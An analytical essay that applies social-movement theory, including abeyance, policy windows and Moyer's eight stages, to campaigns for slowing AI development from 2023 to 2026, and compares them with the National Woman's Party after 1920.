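# How advocacy for slowing AI development can survive long periods of apparent defeat

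## How movements outlast defeat

AI slowdown advocacy is the organised effort to pause, slow or restrict the development of the most capable AI systems through treaties, laws or agreements among developers. Some advocates want a halt until researchers can show that more powerful systems would be safe, while others would settle for strict regulation or a slower pace. Opponents argue that delay would postpone large medical and economic benefits, that less cautious countries or companies would take the lead, and that the dangers are too uncertain to justify slowing down. Since 2023 the advocates have lost many of their fights, and AI has kept advancing quickly. But in late 2026 they have more supporters and public attention than before, which makes it hard to tell how badly they are losing.

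Campaigners for other causes, including American feminists after 1920, atomic scientists after 1945, opponents of nuclear weapons tests and early environmentalists, have lived with the same uncertainty for years or decades. Sociologists and political scientists have developed terms for such periods, and most of these terms concern how to tell a dormant movement from a finished one.

### Four kinds of defeat

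A campaign that loses a vote, loses its members, or sees policy move the wrong way can still succeed later, unless its aim has become impossible.

Lost votes are among the easier defeats to reverse. *The Movement Action Plan* (Moyer, 1987) recounts how opponents of nuclear power took their case to voters in eight American states in 1976 and lost in seven. In Missouri they won by two to one, ending a rule that let utilities charge customers for reactors still under construction. Campaigners then worked to change similar rules elsewhere. In Kern County, California, voters rejected a planned reactor in 1978, two years after a two-to-one vote the other way.

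A fall in membership does not necessarily mean that a movement is over. The National Woman's Party, an American suffrage group, continued for decades after most of its members had left. Street protest is also a poor measure of whether a movement is still active. According to ANU's *Understanding the Evolution of Social Movements*, a research project on the Australian women's movement, activists complained as early as 1976 that journalists thought the movement was over because nobody was marching with placards. The movement was only beginning to influence policy at the time.

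Current policy can be a misleading measure of a movement's progress, because what a government or an industry does today reflects decisions made years earlier. By Moyer's count, the number of American reactors in operation rose to 71 by 1978, which looked like defeat to their opponents. But the total number operating or under construction fell from 260 to 237 in 1975 and 1976, and then to 195 by 1978.

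An aim becomes impossible when the thing campaigners wanted to prevent has happened and nobody can undo it. A campaign against a dam ends, or has to take up a different aim, when the reservoir fills. A campaign to stop anyone from building an AI system of a certain capability is over once developers have built one and copies are in circulation, but a campaign to restrict later systems can continue.

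A defeat is merely apparent if the aim is still achievable and some people are still organised to pursue it. Both conditions need evidence, and scholars have no simple test. The ANU researchers set out, among other things, to develop criteria for judging whether a movement is flourishing, dormant or over.

### A movement in waiting

Abeyance is a period in which a movement cannot win or recruit widely but keeps a core of people, ideas and organisation alive. The sociologist Verta Taylor introduced the term to the study of social movements in a 1989 article on American feminism. *Abeyance structure* (Johsua, 2009) explains that Taylor was arguing against scholars who treated the feminism of the 1960s as if it had come from nowhere, although it had many ties to the campaign for the vote that ended in 1920. Taylor took the term from Ephraim Mizruchi, who had used it for the ways societies contain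 marginal and dissident groups and so preserve order. She used it to study how dissidents preserve their protest.

An abeyance structure is an organisation or network that carries a movement through such a period until it grows again. Taylor identified five features that help one last. Temporality means length of service. A small group that stays for many years holds an organisation together better than a large one with constant turnover. Purposive commitment is attachment to the cause and its methods, which keeps members from leaving when rewards shrink and success looks remote. Exclusiveness means the group narrows to a small circle of like-minded activists, just enough to run it. Centralisation puts decisions and expertise in a few hands, so that some work continues in the worst years. Culture is the shared beliefs that give people a reason to stay in a group that the rest of society has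 marginalised.

Johsua's example is the Ligue communiste révolutionnaire, a French Trotskyist party that grew dramatically during the protests of May 1968 and lost much of its base in the 1980s. Old friendships and shared beliefs kept a core of members in the party, which still had premises and a printing press. Many members meanwhile put their energy into trade unions and campaigning associations. The party's fortunes improved with the French protest movement of late 1995. Johsua notes that Taylor's definition leaves it unclear whether the abeyance structure in such a case is the dwindling party or the other organisations where its activists kept working. This matters in practice because a shrinking organisation's membership list can't distinguish people who have given up from people who have left to carry on the cause elsewhere.

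Surviving this way has drawbacks. Leaders may turn to retention framing, which means restating a cause to keep committed activists, often making it less appealing to everyone else. ANU also cites work by Traci Sawyers and David Meyer on movements that withdraw from politics during abeyance. They identified policy losses and suggested that activists could have mobilised successfully if they had made different choices. Australian feminists had won a place inside government early, but those gains proved precarious once visible activity outside government faded.

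Sustaining organisations are small, durable bodies that keep a cause alive between campaigns, while mobilising organisations exist to bring in many people quickly for one campaign. Moyer saw tension between these two roles in the anti-nuclear groups of the 1970s. New local groups with little formal structure could decide quickly and invent tactics, but after about six months the loose structure wore people out and allowed an informal hierarchy to develop. Professional organisations with boards, staff and Washington offices lasted through the quiet years but achieved little in them because they lacked public support.

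Some statistical evidence supports the value of organisations that last. In *The Sequencing of Social Movements*, Minkoff (1997) modelled how civil rights protest, and growth in the number of civil rights organisations, affected feminist activism in the United States between 1955 and 1985. Growth in organisations helped protest spread from one movement to the other. Protest also encouraged activism by other groups, but only when political conditions were favourable. In Minkoff's theory, the benefit is limited because organisations in a crowded field compete for the same money and attention. The study covers a period of expansion, so it only indirectly supports keeping an office open through a decline.

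### Openings in politics

A movement in abeyance waits for political opportunity, meaning conditions outside the movement, such as a split among elites, that make its success more likely. In *Protest and Political Opportunities*, Meyer (2004) traces the idea to Peter Eisinger's 1973 study of why some American cities had riots over race and poverty in the late 1960s and others did not. Riots were most likely in cities whose governments were partly open and partly closed to ordinary participation. Open governments gave people easier ways to be heard, while closed ones discouraged or repressed them before protest could develop.

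Splits among elites matter most in the nuclear case. Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that large movements against nuclear weapons generally follow a falling-out among experts and officials, after which the losing side turns to the public for help. New tactics and slogans matter less. In earlier work, Meyer and William Gamson acknowledged that the concept of political opportunity could become "a sponge that soaks up every aspect of the social movement environment". If any favourable change counts as an opportunity, anyone can explain a success afterwards by pointing to one.

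The political scientist John Kingdon gave a more exact account of how an issue reaches the point where government might act. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes his three "streams", which run separately most of the time. In the problem stream, officials come to see a situation as a problem they ought to address. In the policy stream, experts and advocates develop proposals that could be put into practice. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the public mood. A policy window is a short period when the three coincide and a law or treaty can pass. Before it opens, Kingdon's successful advocates "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*), because attention often moves on before anyone can design a workable policy.

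A focusing event is a sudden, visible event, such as an accident, that pushes a problem up the political agenda. Signé cites Thomas Birkland's finding that such events do not open policy windows automatically, and that much depends on whether the causes and harms are clear and whether organised groups are ready to act. Later scholars also split Kingdon's window in two. A campaign can win a proposal or a commitment during the agenda window, but the proposal can still fail during the separate decision window, when further bargaining and vetoes determine whether it becomes law.

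Research on AI policy gives another reason for caution about public attention. In a 2024 study that Signé describes, Daniel Schiff found that public discussion of AI on social media led the attention of American policymakers only when it concerned the economic side of AI. Discussion of ethics had no such influence. Advocates' opponents also work in the three streams. Signé cites research on how large technology companies help define which AI problems deserve notice, offer their own products as the solution, and lobby.

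### Why mass concern fades

Demobilisation is the loss of members, money and activity after a movement's peak. Almost every mass movement goes through it, and scholars disagree about the cause.

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in which public interest in a problem rises and then fades. At first only experts and interest groups worry about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is also euphorically confident that society can fix the problem soon. In the third stage, people learn what a solution would cost and that millions of them benefit from what causes the problem, as drivers benefit from the cars that make smog. Interest then declines because some people are discouraged, some would rather not think about the problem, some are bored, and a newer issue is emerging. In the last stage, the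 problem receives less attention, with occasional revivals. But it still gets more attention on average than it did before the public discovered it, and agencies and programmes created during the enthusiastic period usually persist.

Meyer, writing about nuclear weapons, objects that explaining the decline of protest by fatigue overlooks the government's role. Meyer thinks mass concern declines when political institutions appear able to manage a problem, whether or not they have solved it. Movements form around demands short enough for a placard. Once officials reopen arms talks or soften their language, those demands seem less urgent, protest seems less worth the effort, and a broad coalition becomes difficult to hold together. A partial victory, in which a movement wins some of what it demanded, may therefore weaken pressure for the rest. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which severely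 limited weapons for shooting down missiles, pleased campaigners who wanted to preserve nuclear deterrence, but those who had hoped to end the arms race could hardly boast about it. Gornick and Meyer, in *Changing Political Opportunity*, therefore propose judging a movement's success by both the change in policy and the change in the movement's prospects for mobilising again.

If Downs is right, attention should fall once people understand the cost of a solution, even if the government has done nothing, and it should fall faster when a new issue emerges. Meyer's account instead implies that attention should fall after a concession or a show of competence, and that protest should revive when officials abandon the policy that had reassured people and exclude its defenders. Campaigners who accept Downs's account should use a brief spell of attention to set up institutions that will outlast it,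 while those who accept Meyer's should decide before any concession arrives how much of it to claim as a victory and what to ask for next.

Both may be right about different problems. Downs applied the cycle only to domestic problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are no longer dramatic, if they ever were. Nuclear war would hurt everyone. AI has features of both, because many people benefit from using it now and the catastrophe that some slowdown advocates fear would hurt everyone.

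### When activists believe they have lost

In February 1978 Bill Moyer, a veteran trainer of activists, went to meet 45 organisers from the Clamshell Alliance, a New England group that opposed nuclear power. The previous spring the police had arrested 1,414 of its supporters at the site of the Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire, and hundreds of new local groups had formed around the country. Moyer expected the organisers to be cheerful, but they arrived dejected because construction at Seabrook was continuing. He sat up most of the night sketching a model to persuade them that they were succeeding.

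The finished model has eight stages. A movement begins in normal times, when few people notice the problem. Its members then show that official channels have failed, conditions ripen, and a shocking event sets off mass protest, which Moyer called take-off. The fifth stage is a crisis of powerlessness among activists, the sixth is majority public support, the seventh is success, and the eighth is defending and extending the gains. Moyer claimed that the fifth and sixth stages happen together. Within a year or two of take-off, public opposition to the official policy climbs from about 30 per cent to 50 per cent, while many activists conclude that they have failed. They expected to win in two years, but changing a policy against determined resistance often takes decades. The work has also moved from large demonstrations to quieter local organising, so the press reports that the movement is dead.

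The nuclear figures are weaker evidence for Moyer's view than they seem. The drop from 260 reactors to 237 came before the Seabrook arrests, so the mass movement that followed the arrests cannot have caused it. Moyer complained that commentators attributed the industry's decline to cost overruns, high interest rates and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The accidents came too late to explain the cancellations up to 1978, but costs and interest rates remain possible causes.

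A more general objection is that a model that treats despair as a sign of progress can excuse any defeat. Mark and Paul Engler, who admire Moyer, acknowledge in openDemocracy's *Surviving the ups and downs of social movements* that activists could take his stages as a promise that things will work out if they wait, and that some movements simply fail. They suggest checking whether public support is growing. Pessimism is justified when a movement repels potential supporters, for instance because its remaining members have turned to militant tactics that appeal only to one another, but misplaced when public sympathy keeps rising after media coverage fades.

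This is a better test than mood, and campaigners can apply it with ordinary polls, but it measures only part of what they need to know. Schiff's results suggest that politicians respond to some public concerns about AI but not others. Supporters who have not yet reached Downs's third stage may also change their minds when they realize what sacrifices slowing AI would require.

Moyer also drew the stages from successful movements, and failed ones presumably went through a period of despair too. The sociologist Doug McAdam calls this error "selection on the dependent variable," in which scholars study movements that became large and then treat whatever came before as the cause. In *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, McAdam describes a study he did with Hilary Boudet to avoid this error. They looked at 20 American communities that faced risky energy projects. Theory predicted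 opposition in many of them, but only one produced a movement. It was short and tame, and it accounted for 24 of the 28 protests in the sample. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project for its jobs.

McAdam and Boudet were studying how movements start, but the same error can distort any lesson about how they last. A fair test of abeyance would include groups that stayed committed for thirty years and disbanded when their last members died, but historians have had little reason to write about those. Feminists, test-ban campaigners and environmentalists are famous partly because they eventually had some success. Their histories can show how a movement survived a bad period, but not how likely another movement is to survive by doing the same things. The world federalists are a useful case because they never got the world government they wanted.

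## Campaigns to slow AI, 2023 to 2026

The campaign to slow AI is far younger than world federalism and has been a public movement for less than four years. Its supporters have failed in almost every attempt to slow development directly. They have had more success defending existing state laws, and in 2026 they gained support from people who run the companies they want to restrain.

### From the pause letter to the end of Biden's order

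In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026).

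No leading developer stopped, and no government stepped in. The signatories had described the obstacle themselves when they wrote that competition pushes laboratories to cut corners on safety. A company that paused alone would have given its rivals six months to catch up or pull ahead. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all signed it, which was probably easier because it didn't commit them to any action.

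The next attempt was a California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training a model to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the model down. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The bill would have slowed development only indirectly, by adding work and legal risk. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message he objected that it singled out models by cost and size, whether or not they were used in risky settings. He thought this might give the public a false sense of security while smaller models caused harm.

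In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump, who regarded the order as an obstacle to innovation, revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do this alone because Congress had never put the reporting rule into law.

### Congress declines to block state laws

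The United States had no general federal law on AI, so states had begun writing their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Supporters of the ban said that companies could not innovate under fifty different sets of rules. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

This was the most lopsided result in the record, but it was not a vote to slow AI. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected to losing their powers, and senators worried about losing state laws that protect children online or stop companies from imitating musicians' voices. Slowdown advocates benefited because a much larger coalition wanted to defeat the same proposal.

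That September, exactly a year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047. Large developers must now publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. SB 53 is the clearest example so far of a failed AI campaign later producing a law, although passing it required dropping much of what made the first bill controversial.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at virtually all economically useful work. The 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause, but this prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, as well as strong public support. Bengio signed again, joined by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, and Steve Wozniak,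 a co-founder of Apple. No government adopted the prohibition. Critics questioned whether any country would keep to a worldwide halt more than whether one would be desirable.

In December 2025 Trump resumed the federal effort against state AI laws by signing an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every such federal move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By October 2026 the dispute had reached the courts, with Colorado's law as the test case (Addicting Info, *Who gets to regulate AI?*).

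Members of Congress also tried again in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Although the draft included twice-yearly audits of the leading laboratories, House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

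### New allies in 2026

Campaigners had meanwhile been looking for support beyond AI researchers. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, called for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its endorsers included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America, alongside groups such as Pause AI that exist to slow development. The declaration changed no law, but at least three of its endorsers (Public Citizen, UltraViolet and Evitable) became partners in a national walkout seven months later.

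In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies launched an open letter, which Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The letter later reached 1,171 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from employees at the world's biggest AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing AI development. The employees wanted the ability to slow down because they thought AI might soon automate AI research and because no company or country would slow down alone. Someone could sign without believing that the time to slow down had come, but news coverage made the letter sound stronger than it was. ABC7's *Employees at the world's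 biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) is typical.

Company leaders went further. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). But Amodei still opposes a general pause, and none of the four promised to stop alone.

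Some of their staff were blunter. Irreplaceable's campaign page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. It also quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Early that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced development.

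In an unusually public split among elites, leading developers wanted to slow the pace of AI development, but President Trump did not. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that his reason was that China might gain an advantage.

### How many people marched

The protests were small despite these allies. In *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, Torrez (2026) counted about two dozen people outside a large technology conference on 17 September, five days after Amodei's statement.

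The main event of the autumn was the "Freeze AI Now" walkout on 20 October. Irreplaceable, a group founded in August by climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders, organised it to demand a halt to development while the public and Congress set rules. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported beforehand that students in Massachusetts planned to call for a national freeze and more public oversight. Rallies took place across 50 cities and campuses, but only about two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). If every site had drawn the same number, the national total would have been about 1,200, though some campuses may have drawn many more. Irreplaceable itself drew a comparison with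 the million people who filled Central Park for a nuclear freeze in 1982.

London had the larger marches. Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, published on 24 November 2026, reports that hundreds of people had marched there the previous weekend with Pause AI UK, which organised the march, to demand a pause in advanced AI and stricter regulation. More than 300 people had joined a similar march in February. The months between the two marches brought alarming incidents and warnings from inside the industry, but "hundreds" is too vague to show whether the movement grew over that time.

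Opponents have noticed how small the protests are. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, a post on a conservative blog, Eastman (2026) dismisses the September protests as staged. The low turnouts do suggest that organisers can call out few people on a weekday. But they are poor evidence that the worry is artificial, since polls and election results suggest it is real.

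### The midterm elections

AI was a significant national campaign issue in the elections of 3 November 2026 and attracted large donations, much of them through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

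Their most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the safety side lost an experienced ally, but the result was not a vote against its position.

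In November, Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future had spent more on this race than on any other competitive one, backing Graham through its affiliates. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts AI spending for Graham at nearly $4.1 million, while Stan gives $4.8 million.

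White also found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, after spending $74.7 million on the losing campaigns. More than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in the Ohio Senate race, so the total is weak evidence about AI. Groups that favour regulation also had mixed results. Public First spent $600,000 against a Colorado Republican who lost, but had also spent $960,000 in a primary to help an Alabama Republican who then lost in November.

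Voters were clearer about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI, and rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, by Stan's count. Several winning candidates raised the subject in their victory speeches. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Sherrod Brown of Ohio telling supporters, "I do not work for data centers."

Journalists disagree about how much this mattered nationally. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures. Hashim's reading fits the results better. Democrats won across the country, including where AI groups had spent little or nothing, so candidates with AI money may have lost for unrelated reasons.

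The results could still affect AI policy. Hashim thinks strong AI legislation would be much more likely under a Democratic Congress, but he thinks the party is unlikely to hold more than 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if all are present. Any law to slow AI before 2029 would therefore need Republican votes and probably Trump's signature.

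Data centres may be affected sooner. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of the planned expansion in American data-centre capacity. If so, the strongest practical limit on AI would come from residents who object to a building near their homes. Many of them have no opinion about superintelligence. Companies could respond by building elsewhere.

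### The case against slowing down

Opponents of a slowdown argue first that it would do harm. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because people would die of causes that better AI might have prevented. On this view, advocates of a slowdown count the possible victims of AI but ignore the certain victims of disease, poverty and accidents. The argument is strongest against a long halt to all AI research and weaker against a short delay limited to the most capable systems, because doctors and scientists could keep using the existing ones. Any delay would help only if researchers used the extra time to make AI safer.

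Trump's argument against slowing AI is competition with China, which is probably also the most influential argument in Washington. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, responded to the superintelligence statement by warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Alibaba, a Chinese company whose chief executive had announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuing superintelligence. On this view, even governments that would prefer a worldwide halt have reason to keep going as long as their rivals might.

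Roussel and colleagues tested that reasoning with a game-theoretic model in which two states each choose to race or to pause. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure derived from surveys of AI researchers. The result depends on how bad a government thinks uncontrolled superintelligence would be, compared with the value of winning safely. If the expected damage is great enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If it is somewhat lower, each prefers to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. If governments fear losing the race more than they fear catastrophe, both race, which is most likely when neither has much of a lead.

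The model shows that the China argument depends on how great governments judge the danger to be. It does not show that governments have changed their judgement, and Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letters of 2023 and 2025. The China argument also applies mainly to one country stopping alone, whereas most advocates of a full pause want an international agreement. Critics reply that nobody could be sure China was complying with such an agreement.

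The third objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry's established companies shape the rules to their own advantage. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, used the phrase to describe the legislation that Amodei proposed in November 2026. Anthropic can afford testing and reporting more easily than a new competitor or a university group that gives its models away. Anthropic's support for Public First adds to the suspicion, because the company is helping to elect the people who would write the rules.

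This is a serious objection to licences and to audits that only large companies can pass. It is weaker against a cap on capability, which would bind the leaders first and let others catch up. It also doesn't explain why teachers' unions and church groups have joined the campaign. The industry is also divided, since OpenAI's president is among the main donors to the network that wants lighter rules.

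### What the polls have asked

The advocates' case looks strongest in public opinion, although pollsters have asked about several different things. In the most useful recent survey, the AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 American adults online and by telephone between 24 and 28 September 2026. Asked about the pace of AI development in the United States, 64 per cent chose "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow", with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought development was too fast.

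About eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of innovation, and slightly fewer of competition with China. So the argument that has the most influence with the president was among the least persuasive to the public. But the question about pace didn't include a specific policy or any downsides, so people who think AI is moving too fast may still oppose a law to slow it.

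CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported another September poll, which found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but many were optimistic about scientific advances. These views are closer to Amodei's position than to that of the people who walked out in October.

In 2023 about 60 per cent of Americans supported the proposed six-month pause, and 43 per cent told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute was polling on its own proposal, but Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos survey supported the result.

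These figures do not show a trend, because the 2023 poll and the two that found 64 per cent, in 2025 and 2026, all asked different questions. Mark and Paul Engler recommend checking whether support is growing, but that would require asking the same question over several years. The polls do show that majorities have been sympathetic since the beginning, so it is hard to blame the early defeats on public hostility. The problem was that few voters cared enough to change their vote, and in 2026 most of those who did seem to have been thinking about data centres.

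### What is binding, what is promised and what was lost

The EU's AI Act is the strictest general law on advanced AI. Since 2 August 2026 it has allowed the European Commission to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. In the United States, California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. None of these laws limits how capable a system may become or how quickly a company may build the next one.

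| Status in early December 2026 | Measure | Effect on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | EU AI Act | Can keep an unsafe model off the European market |
| Binding | California's SB 53 | Requires safety plans and incident reports |
| Passed, not yet in force | New York's RAISE Act | Places similar duties on large developers |
| Passed by local voters | Restrictions on data centres | May delay new computing capacity |
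| Promised | Company leaders' support for a slower pace | Voluntary, with no agreed timetable |
| Requested | International tools for pacing development | None until governments build them |
| Proposed | Sanders and Casar's bill | Would pause advanced development if passed |
| Under challenge | States' power to regulate AI | Survived the Senate vote, now before the courts |
| Lost | Six-month pause of 2023 | No leading developer stopped |
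| Lost | SB 1047 | Vetoed, then partly revived in SB 53 |
| Lost | Biden's reporting rule | Revoked |

Campaigners have failed to win the pause they demanded in March 2023, and the binding laws mostly require companies to explain what they are doing. Those who wanted transparency and outside inspection have won part of what they asked for, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

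The campaign also has more endorsements, money and political attention in late 2026 than at any time before. It is harder to say that mobilisation has peaked, because movements at their peak have usually filled streets or signed up many members, and this one has drawn a few hundred people in London and a few dozen in San Francisco. If Meyer's account of the nuclear movements also holds for AI, the largest protests may still be to come, because the split among elites became open only in July. But a new federal law on audits could satisfy many of the recent allies first, leaving those who want a halt with a smaller coalition than they have now.

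## The National Woman's Party after 1920

American feminists lost most of their coalition after August 1920, when the Nineteenth Amendment gave women the vote and most suffragists considered the job done. (It was not done for black women in the South, who had no secure right to vote until 1965, as Cobble (2009) points out.)

The National Woman's Party had been the militant wing of the suffrage campaign, and its members had gone to prison for picketing the White House. Its leader, Alice Paul, regarded the vote as only a start. In 1923 her allies in Congress introduced an Equal Rights Amendment to the Constitution, which would have guaranteed men and women the same legal rights. By 1945 the party worked on little besides the amendment. Verta Taylor based her account of abeyance on the party's history between 1945 and the 1960s. *Abeyance* (Taylor and Crossley, 2022) describes abeyance as a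 "holding pattern".

### One demand and its opponents

The amendment's most determined opponents were other women activists. *On Account of Sex* (Harrison, 1989) describes a coalition of unions, religious groups and reform organisations that worked with the Women's Bureau, an office in the Department of Labor. The coalition's members had spent decades winning state laws that limited women's working hours, set their minimum wages and barred them from night work. They feared the amendment would wipe out these laws and leave factory workers worse off.

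The party replied that such laws kept women out of good jobs. In 1923 Wisconsin's attorney general ruled that the state legislature could keep refusing to employ women because the work required "unseasonable" hours. But most party members were wealthy and highly educated, and had little to lose if the laws disappeared.

The Second World War briefly helped the National Woman's Party, because politicians wanted to reward women for their war work. By 1944 both major parties had endorsed the Equal Rights Amendment, and in July 1946 the Senate voted for it by 38 to 35, short of the two-thirds it needed. But the public mood was already turning against feminism. The popular 1947 book *Modern Woman: The Lost Sex* called it a "deep illness". The Feminist Majority Foundation's *A Passion for the Possible* reports that Doris Stevens, a veteran of the party, wrote to a friend in 1946 wondering whether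 people at the start of the Dark Ages had known what was happening to them.

In 1950 Senator Carl Hayden of Arizona found a way to defeat the amendment without voting against it. He proposed adding a clause to protect any "rights, benefits, or exemptions" that the law already gave women. This allowed senators to support both equality and special treatment, and they passed the amendment with Hayden's clause by 63 to 19. The party thought the clause cancelled the rest of the amendment and preferred no amendment at all. The Senate attached the clause again in 1953, after 64 senators and 255 representatives had pledged their support for the amendment.

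### A few hundred women and a house

By Taylor's figures, the party had about 60,000 members in the last years of the suffrage campaign, 4,000 by 1945 and 1,400 by 1952. It listed 627 active members in 1947 and 200 in 1952. Harrison thinks the party greatly inflated the 4,000 figure, because only about 600 women were paying annual dues.

The party lost most of its members long before the hostile years after the war. It claimed only 10,000 members in the 1920s, so roughly five in six had left within a decade of winning the vote. *The pitfalls of winning* (Faupel, 2010) helps explain this loss. It compares the party's periodicals between 1910 and 1930 with those of the larger, more moderate suffrage organisation, and finds that single-issue groups reacted faster and more sharply to changes around them and found it harder to keep people mobilised over the long term.

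The women who remained were mostly veterans of the suffrage campaign, and many had given their adult lives to the cause. The party also had money. *How "Sex" Got Into Title VII* (Freeman, 1991) notes that the party relied more on legacies and rich benefactors than on a large membership, so it could lose nearly all its members and stay open. Money is not among Taylor's five features of a lasting abeyance structure, but it is doubtful that those five would have been enough without it.

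The benefactor Alva Belmont bought the party a house on Capitol Hill in 1929. Members lived there, lobbied from it and rented rooms to visiting scholars and campaigners. Jones's *A Citadel of Women's Independence* quotes the historian Leila Rupp on how close this community became, with one member wondering in 1945 whether the others would accept a married woman. The house was also a burden. Less than a month after the party dedicated it in January 1931, a congressional committee held a hearing on a bill to demolish it, and members spent much of the next forty years paying for repairs and defending it against Congress.

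Paul controlled the party and wanted it to be a small, disciplined group of Washington lobbyists who would follow her directions. Most members agreed with her, and one called the party "an 'elect body' with a single point of agreement". When it needed to show large numbers of supporters, it spoke through a joint committee of organisations that supported the amendment, with a combined membership of between five and six million. Few of these members did any work for the amendment, but their numbers looked impressive to Congress.

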